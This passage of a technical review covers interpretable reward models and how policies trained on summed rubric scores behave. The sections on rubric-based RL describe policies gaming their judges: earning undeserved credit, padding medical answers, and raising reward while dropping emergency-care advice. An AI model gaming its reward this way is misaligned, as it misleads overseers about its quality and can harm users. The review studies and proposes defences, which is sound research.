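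MiCRo adds a term that favours spreading the weights evenly, to stop one expert from dominating. Shen and colleagues concluded that the experts disentangle diverse preferences, because different experts did best on different test categories. But they used the test data to pick the best expert for each category, which inflates the scores, as it did for the PCA method's heads.

In June 2026, Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept this architecture and replaced MiCRo's extra term with three regularisers, which are terms that penalise unwanted structure:

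loss = preference loss + λ₁·H(weights for each prompt) − λ₂·H(average weights) + λ₃·(average squared correlation between experts)

H is entropy, scaled so that 1 means equal weights. The λ₁ term pushes the router to send each prompt to few experts. On its own, this term could lead the router to send every prompt to one expert, so the λ₂ term keeps all the experts in use across a batch of prompts. The λ₃ term penalises experts whose score differences rise and fall together.

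The researchers tested this on Reddit questions, which they had sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained five experts without showing them the categories, then labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation questions where it had the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test questions that belong to its category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on it.

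| | Ordinary training | MiCRo | Three regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of routing weights | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation (points) | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

MiCRo's router gives every expert almost the same weight on every prompt, which the extra term in its training objective encourages. The experts are therefore poor candidates for separate labels.

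Purity can be misleading because it depends only on how prompts rank by weight. A router can score well on tiny differences between nearly equal weights. Also, 41% of the test questions are academic, so an expert that ignored the prompt would still score about 41% under that label. In the runs used to tune the regularisers, the highest purity, 92%, came from a router that sent nearly everything to one expert. Specialisation is better evidence because it requires the experts to score answers differently.

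The labels don't always show where an expert is strongest, either. In one run, the "fiction" expert was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions.

### The price of interpretability

The regularisers lower accuracy by 2.7 points on the Reddit questions and by 1.0 point (from 84.8% to 83.8%) on preference-700K, a large collection of preference pairs from several sources. A single reward head scored 70.7% on the Reddit questions and 83.5% on preference-700K, so the regularised model loses most or all of the accuracy gained by using several experts, but falls little, if at all, below the single head.

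Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to imperfect routing, since the most accurate expert often doesn't get the most weight. This seems to be only part of the explanation. By their own figures, sending every question to the best expert for its category would have given 68.9% accuracy in the run they analysed, slightly lower than the 69.6% it actually reached. Recovering the loss would require finer routing within categories.

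The benefit appears when the model has to adapt. The researchers froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 labelled examples of one criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They used MiCRo's method, which multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−loss/τ) and trains the router to reproduce the rescaled weights. The parameter τ controls how sharply the weights shift towards the experts with the lowest loss. The table gives the average over seven criteria from RPR, the dataset used to test the PCA method.

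| Training data and base network | Ordinary experts: gain | Final accuracy | Regularised experts: gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700K, Llama 3B | 9.6 points | 53.5% | 25.8 points | 72.1% |
| 700K, Qwen 8B | 21.5 points | 65.9% | 36.1 points | 80.2% |
| LMArena, Llama 3B | 16.4 points | 78.7% | 21.8 points | 79.2% |

Interpretability therefore slightly reduces performance if everyone shares one reward, but the same training can improve performance by more than that if preferences differ. The size of the benefit depends on the data. With LMArena, the two kinds of expert perform almost equally well, and an ordinary ensemble of 20 reward models does slightly better than either, at 80.0%. As in the tests of the PCA method, each set of examples also illustrated a single known criterion, and adapting to one criterion is easier than adapting to a person.

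These gains show that the experts differ, but not that their labels are right. If all the experts score A above B, no set of routing weights can make B win, so routing can change few rankings when the experts behave alike. Random heads also differ, and they adapted surprisingly well in the PCA tests, but Wang and colleagues did not include them here. When the model adapted to "innovativeness", the expert whose weight rose most was labelled as handling questions with a factual error, a fallacy or an absurd premise.

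A steering experiment tests the labels more directly. Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on RPR prompts that stated the desired criterion, and matched each criterion to the expert whose top prompts mentioned it most. They then deleted the criterion from the test prompts and raised that expert's weight by hand. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the choices the model got wrong without the expert, and rarely changed correct ones to wrong ones. Raising a randomly chosen expert's weight also changed many choices, though the matched expert did better. The training prompts named the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show that labels found in ordinary preference data would work as well.

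### Which prompts an expert receives and how it scores answers

On preference-700K, a language model labelled each expert after reading the 20 prompts that gave that expert the most weight. A label such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" describes the question but can't show whether the expert rewards correct working, a neat layout or a confident tone, because the router doesn't take the answers as input.

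The same group made this correction in August 2026. Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *Beyond Routing Weights*, replaced the routing weight with the contribution contrast:

Δcₖ = πₖ(x) · [ rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B) ]

Expert k's contrast is the amount it adds to A's lead over B, and the contrasts of all the experts sum to that lead. In an invented example, three experts compare two answers to a legal question.

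| Expert | Routing weight | A's score minus B's | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Blunt advice | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Concrete detail | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.12 |

The legal expert has most of the weight but the least influence, because it scores the two answers almost equally. Answer A wins because of its detail.

The researchers also applied the regularisers to the contribution contrasts. To label an expert, they gave a language model the ten pairs with the largest contrasts and asked what the expert favoured. On Reddit data, routing weights had produced the label "Asks for legal advice or information about rights and laws", while this method produced "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps". The new label describes the answers, and people can check whether the description is correct.

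Another language model checked the labels by judging held-out examples against each one. Description fidelity is the rank correlation between those judgements and the expert's or feature's actual values. The comparison included two sparse autoencoder methods. SARM builds the autoencoder's features into a reward model, and WIMHF uses them to describe preference data and predict choices. The last two columns show how often removing a component changed the decision on its top-ranked pairs.

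| Method | Fidelity, 700K | Fidelity, Reddit | Decisions changed, 700K | Decisions changed, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| WIMHF | 0.202 | 0.232 | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Routing weights | 0.264 | 0.344 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Contribution contrast | 0.357 | 0.421 | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Contribution contrast has the best labels on both datasets, but a correlation of 0.357 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. Three of its 20 experts on 700K also share the label "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". The comparison is somewhat uneven because SARM and WIMHF each had one run while the other methods had five, and WIMHF used its own split of the data.

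One short phrase may also not be enough to describe a reward expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert inside a language model's layers specialises in a collection of unrelated narrow features rather than one broad domain. If reward experts are similar, a label based on ten examples could describe part of an expert's role accurately and miss the rest.

### Why removing an expert seldom changes the decision

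Removing an expert reverses a decision only if the remaining experts together favour the other answer. In the legal example, removing the detail expert leaves −0.13, so B wins. Removing either of the other experts leaves A ahead.

In practice, the experts usually agree on the pairs where their contrasts are largest. On 700K, an expert chose the right answer on 94.4% of its top-ranked pairs, and the other experts averaged 92.7% on the same pairs. Removing one expert and keeping the other 19 rarely changes the decision. Without regularisers, the experts on Reddit data became nearly identical, and removing one changed only 0.02% of decisions.

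The removal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much an expert matters. It also varies erratically with the number of experts. For contribution contrast on Reddit, it was 0.06% with 10 experts, 7.9% with 20 and 0.5% with 30.

The effect on the size of A's lead is more informative, and we can calculate it without an experiment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an explanation should predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Contribution contrast does this exactly, because setting an expert's score to zero changes A's lead by that expert's contrast. But it is still uncertain whether the label describes the expert.

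### Inside ArmoRM and an ordinary reward model

The arithmetic is exact because the experts run in parallel at the end of the network, so none feeds into another. The layers below do feed into one another. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined ArmoRM and an ordinary reward model, Skywork, which has a single reward head. Both models have 32 layers with two blocks per layer, and the final embedding is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of the 64 blocks. Multiplying each term in that sum by the reward head's coefficients gives its contribution to the reward.

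Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching, which replaces a block's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and reruns the rest of the network. Blocks with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last layers contributed most, but patching the first layer had the largest effect.

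An early block can matter greatly while contributing little directly, because every later block uses its output. Nadaf also suggests that patching late blocks has little effect because parallel paths compensate for them. Such compensation can't explain the result for the last block, which is followed only by a normalisation step, so the two methods may have measured different quantities.

The evidence is also thin, since each model was tested on only three preference pairs, one per category. For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the average of the 19 objectives' coefficients, which leaves out the gate that sets their weights for each prompt. The result is a good reason not to treat a contribution from inside the network as a causal effect, but it provides little evidence about whether ArmoRM's 19 objectives measure what their names describe.

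### When another property earns the label

A wrong label can still fit held-out cases if the property it names usually occurs together with the one the component detects. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* found this problem in features meant to track good reasoning. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's embeddings of 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. A small set of its features separated the two groups cleanly.

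But the groups differed in more than reasoning. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones, and 99% of good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of bad ones. A simple classifier using only length, the boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using words and phrases reached 0.83. The features could therefore separate the groups by detecting finished solutions.

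Measuring the separation on the same data used to choose the features that best separated the groups also exaggerated the result. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, the selected features scored 0.79 and the full set scored 0.005. A general-purpose autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that separated the groups well enough to be selected.

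These were small, single runs, so some feature may still track reasoning. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly concluded that many apparent reasoning features are better explained as linguistic cues. To expose the labeling error, a test has to include complete solutions with bad reasoning and unfinished ones with good reasoning. More held-out solutions from the same source wouldn't expose it.

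Researchers can create such cases by rewriting answers, but a language model asked to make a review negative may also correct its typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites twice. It turns a positive review negative, turns that version positive again, and compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have had their typos corrected, so that effect cancels. For answers scored by ArmoRM, the twice-rewritten versions had a different distribution of rewards from the originals, which shows that a single rewrite would have given a biased estimate. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. If making an answer more helpful also makes it longer, the estimate still includes the effect of length.

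In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of three reward models' choices by rewriting the answers. If the explanation is that the model rewards concrete examples, adding examples to the losing answer should raise its reward, and removing them from the winning answer should lower it. The explanations predicted the models' preferences with 82% to 92% accuracy, but only 38% to 48% passed both tests. If the rewrites had moved rewards up or down at random, up to a quarter would have passed. Some failures may come from bad rewrites, but predicting a preference is much easier than identifying its cause.

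### Which senses of "interpretable" hold up

Having a name is easy, and every design discussed here except the PCA method and the personal models with learned features supplies one.

When a reward model's last step is to add up its components, each component contributes to the score by construction. Anyone can calculate how much a component contributed to a particular score, though the amount may be tiny. This applies to prompted attributes, rubrics with separate verdicts, ArmoRM's objectives, SARM's features and the experts in a mixture. WIMHF mainly describes datasets, but the same applies to its features when a weighted sum of them predicts people's choices.

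The evidence that the names are accurate is much weaker. For components labelled after training, contribution contrast gives the most accurate names so far, but even those fit only loosely. Routing labels are somewhat accurate about prompts but don't describe what an expert rewards. SARM's labels barely predicted its features on 700K. The August comparison did not include prompted attributes, rubrics or ArmoRM, which take their names from the question, the criterion and the rating scale respectively. These names are accurate if the judge or the fitted head responds to the named property rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Rewriting the answers could test this.

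## What happens when a system is trained against the sum of its components?

A reward model with accurately named components can still train a policy badly. The list of components may omit a quality that people care about. The judge may give credit for something a response doesn't contain. Or the sum may let one component make up for another when it shouldn't, as when a reminder to drink fluids offsets a missing instruction to call an ambulance. In each case the reward rises while the answers get worse, but the remedies differ, since improving the judge doesn't add a missing quality to the list.

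### When a valued quality is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete list does harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's reward depends on only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model expresses as

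C(s) ≤ 0

where s lists the level of every attribute and C also rises with each one. Once the machine has used up the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, and quality of engagement, which is costly to measure. They leave out diversity, which is also costly to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below 0. One possible path is:

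| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises utility at first, because revenue and engagement had been neglected. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level.

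Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, which would increase its reward.

This may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, meaning that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then maximising any continuous reward that rises with the attributes it includes, but omits at least one, eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, the machine can maximise some incomplete reward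 while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

The condition holds, for example, if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute rises. The theorem covers all positive weights on the listed attributes, so reweighting them can't protect the missing one.

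These assumptions fit some omissions from a language model's reward better than others. A reader's attention is limited, so extra facts compete with conciseness. But better reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more relevant, and a length limit stops an answer from growing indefinitely. The theorem also describes unlimited optimisation of a fixed reward and gives no estimate of how soon the damage starts.

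Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every unlisted attribute constant. A suitable reward can then rise only when utility does, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list. A KL penalty is a crude substitute that discourages change of every kind. The second remedy is to keep revising the reward so that it covers whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resources. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and the person revises the reward before the machine has changed too much.

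### When the judge gives credit by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits the model that judges it against a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models 83% of the time, and the strong judge agreed with it 92% of the time.

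Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative, because a credit did not count as wrong if even one panel model supported it. The share rises under the weak judge because training reinforces undeserved credit as strongly as deserved credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

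The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion (36%), assumed something the response never stated (35%), or accepted a related idea in place of the required one (29%). Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also create more small items to add up, which makes compensation easier.

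Another approach gives the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model only extracts a value from the response, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the correct one. Without the program, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses with no final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool the judge. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95%, so testing only on those would have missed the weakness.

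Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using the panel's scores. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs it tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they didn't show when to stop.

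### Why judges with no rubric preferred the untrained model

Using a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the problem. For the medical policy trained with it, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

On 7-point scales, their ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

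The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could ramble or mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the criteria about truth and faults. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

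This looks like the recommendation example, with completeness included in the reward, conciseness left out, and the two competing for space. The evidence is correlational, though, and comes from one training run per setting. Asking the judges to rate conciseness may also have made them stricter about length than a patient would be.

### When easy points replace a critical one

Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 3 to one critical criterion, recommending emergency care, and a weight of 1 to each of nine easy ones. Answer A misses only the critical criterion and scores 9. Answer B meets it and four easy ones, and scores 7. The designer could instead group the critical criterion with those four, put the other five in a second group, and award a group's total weight only if the answer meets all its criteria. A would then score 5 and B would score 7.

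| | Plain sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything except emergency care | 9/12 | 5/12 |
| B: emergency care and four easy criteria | 7/12 | 7/12 |

Under the sum, A's easy points compensate for its failure to send the patient to hospital. Grouping reverses the ranking.

A weight above 5 on the critical criterion would also put B ahead. But training depends on which points the policy can gain most easily, as well as on how the reward ranks two finished answers. If the policy meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ, then under grouping the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

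(group's weight / total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

Within a group, improving the criterion the policy is least likely to meet raises the reward most. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of meeting the critical criterion and a 90% chance of meeting each easy one in its group. Under the sum, a small increase in the chance of meeting the critical criterion raises the reward three times as much as the same increase for an easy one. Under grouping, it raises the reward 18 times as much, because 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

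The drawback is a harsher reward. If B had earned one of its four easy points in the second group instead of the first, neither group would be complete and B would score 0. The criteria in each group therefore have to belong together.

### What grouping changed in medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested this on real rubrics with a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which voids the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts.

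The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge its answers on two measures. Coverage is its HealthBench score on detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
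|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with critical weights tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall rating using the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,300 characters and met both.

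The faulty incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them with the additive reward. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by deleting the key recommendation and naming an extra item.

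How the criteria are aggregated matters, since grouping them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without changing their wording. But requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem essential, because partial credit and a single overall rating worked equally well. In all these alternatives, no criterion earns points on its own.

A missing component also seems to explain part of the collapse. When the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, the plain sum reached 34.2 on appropriateness, nearly as much as grouping achieved. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1. The paper doesn't count this criterion as part of its method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of the gain comes from training on nearly the same thing the test measures.

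ProRubric still ends 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. It adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000. A strong KL penalty kept the additive policy's appropriateness at 49.3, but its coverage reached only 28.4, so the penalty mostly prevented learning. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judging models preferred the untrained model to the additive policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

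### Where adding the scores did less harm

The same researchers trained policies in three other domains and scored those from all four with general questions, such as whether the answer addresses the request first and omits needless material. The table shows how the scores changed from the untrained model.

| Domain | Sum of criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
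| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training against the sum worked well in writing, where blind judges preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided pair. They also preferred it in dialogue despite the lower score in the table, though one judge did so only narrowly. The judges disagreed in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 99% of decided pairs, apparently because its answers were more complete, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90%.

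The criteria differ in how easily a policy can satisfy them without adding substance. In medicine, just naming an item earned 32% as much as adding substance. In dialogue it earned 13%, and in science and writing it earned nothing detectable. A science criterion might ask for the derivation of a threshold energy, which a policy can't satisfy just by naming it. The science policy lost points by adding correct but unrequested material. The paper does not explain why writing improved.

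On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where breadth is part of the goal, the sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). This fits Keeney's conditions for an additive score, because one more relevant finding in a literature review is worth about the same whether or not the others are there. Emergency advice doesn't meet those conditions, since advice about fluids is worth much less if the patient stays at home.

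### Gates and vetoes

Designers can also limit compensation without forming groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a gate that counts additional criteria only after the response meets the essential ones. The reward is zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In the example above, A would score 0 and B would keep its 7/12. Across 15 tests with questions about images, training with the full system raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on final answers alone, but the main experiments didn't isolate the gate's contribution.

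A veto applies the same idea to known exploits. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any criterion written to block one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a narrower rule for generated images:

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward, which can be negative, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The veto cancels a positive reward but leaves a negative one unchanged, so triggering the detector can't raise a bad image's score. Avoiding the exploit earns no extra reward, so the detector doesn't become another target to maximise.

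Strict rules make some judging errors more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes a group of five only 77% of the time. Undeserved credit matters less inside a group, because it counts only when the rest of the group passes, but one wrong pass on a lone essential criterion opens the gate. Strict rules can also leave the policy little to learn from. In a ProRubric experiment that merged all the criteria into a single group, the responses to a given prompt all received the same reward in about two-thirds of batches, so those batches gave the policy no information about which response was better.

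### Dropping criteria at random

*RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged and removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies "well organised" no longer earns credit every time, because that criterion is sometimes removed. The change needs one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

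The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade them on separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, first at their peak and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Share dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
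| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Ending ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than continuing with dropout, especially in science. But stopping early requires a reliable signal that training has peaked, and dropout helps when a developer has none. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria, though, gave a worse score late in training than dropping none.

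The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest was 3.0 points, when the 4-billion-parameter model's late score rose from 23.2 to 26.2. A second run with the same kind of dropout scored 23.1, so it showed no gain. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Compensation is untouched, because the reward is still a sum. Before the final rescaling, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies a response's average lead over the others by 1 − f and leaves the ranking the same. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance of

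f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is a criterion's weight and δₖ is how far the response's verdict on it differs from the average for that prompt. The noise is greatest when a lead depends on one heavy criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this discourages narrow exploits, but a critical criterion is also a heavy one on which much depends. At 50% dropout, emergency care disappears from the earlier rubric half of the time, and A then beats B by 9/9 to 4/9. A designer could exempt critical criteria from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but did not test.

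### Normalising each component separately

Many recent systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and GRPO converts each total reward r into an advantage,

(r − average) / standard deviation

which determines how strongly training reinforces that response. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this step can erase differences. Take two responses and two yes-or-no components. If one response meets neither component and the other meets one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are exactly the same if the other response meets both.

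GDPO normalises each component across the responses before adding them, then rescales the result over the whole batch. Before that rescaling, the response that meets both components gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. When three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the normalised values are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is still zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives nonzero advantages in this case.

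Separate normalisation also changes the effective weights, because dividing by the standard deviation favours components that few responses meet. If half of all responses meet each easy criterion and a share p meet the critical one, answer A's five extra easy points are worth 5 / 0.5 = 10, and answer B's critical point is worth 3 / √(p(1 − p)). B leads while p is below 10%, but as the policy meets the critical criterion more often, A overtakes B again and stays ahead until p passes 90%. GDPO can therefore give more weight to a rare success, but it doesn't reliably prevent compensation.

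Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the policy learned to be brief first, and its accuracy dropped at the start. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better, because short wrong answers no longer received any reward. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

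| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A change to when the length reward applied raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 points under GDPO. Normalising the rewards separately, without that change, added 2.9 points. Accuracy exceeded the untrained model's only when both changes were made.

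## Do people learn what is rewarding feature by feature?

The people whose judgements train a reward model also had to learn what they like. Suppose they are choosing between objects that come in four colours, four shapes and four textures. Object-based learning means learning a separate value for each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible objects. Feature-based learning means learning a value for each of the 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 colours, shapes and textures, and combining them. A fifth texture would add 16 values to learn with the object-based method but only one with the feature-based method.

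Feature-based learning also lets people estimate the value of things they have never tried. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* (Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child who knows apples and bananas and comes across a green, mushy avocado. The child can use its color and texture to guess whether it is tasty, but the guess may be wrong because not all green fruits are tasty.

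### One trial of each

Both kinds of learning can use the same rule:

new V = old V + α · (r − old V)

Here r is 1 if the choice paid off and 0 if it didn't. The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the value. Suppose every value starts at 0.5, α is 0.2, and a red, rough triangle pays off. The prediction error is 0.5, so the value rises to 0.6.

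An object-based learner makes this change for the red, rough triangle alone. A feature-based learner makes it for red, for rough and for triangle. In Farashahi and colleagues' model, the learner then combines the three feature values p₁, p₂ and p₃ into a value for the object:

p₁p₂p₃ / ( p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) )

| Object | Object-based value | Feature-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Red, rough triangle | 0.60 | 0.77 |
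| Red, rough square | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Red, smooth square | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue, smooth square | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single reward has changed the estimates for 37 of the 64 objects instead of one.

The formula multiplies the odds for each feature, so the logarithm of an object's odds is a sum of one term per feature. Like any additive reward, it therefore can't represent interactions between features. In an extreme case with only two colours and two shapes, red squares and blue triangles are rewarded 80% of the time, and red triangles and blue squares 20%. Each colour and each shape is then rewarded half of the time on average. A feature-based learner will value all four objects equally however long it practises, while an object-based learner will learn the correct value of each.

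### Fast or precise

A learner has to choose between adapting quickly and estimating precisely, which Farashahi and colleagues call the adaptability-precision trade-off. When a reward probability changes, the learner's estimate closes 90% of the gap in an average of 7 updates with a learning rate of 0.3, and 22 with a rate of 0.1. But the faster learner's estimates also vary more with chance outcomes. If an object gives a reward 80% of the time, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.17 at the higher rate and 0.09 at the lower one.

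Feature-based learning eases the trade-off by getting more updates from the same experience. If someone picks all 64 objects equally often, each object comes up once in 64 trials, but each feature value comes up once in four. At the lower learning rate, 22 updates take about 1,400 trials for an object and 88 for a feature value. The learner can therefore keep a low learning rate and still adapt fairly fast. Some precision is still lost, because the object's estimate now contains the errors of three feature values.

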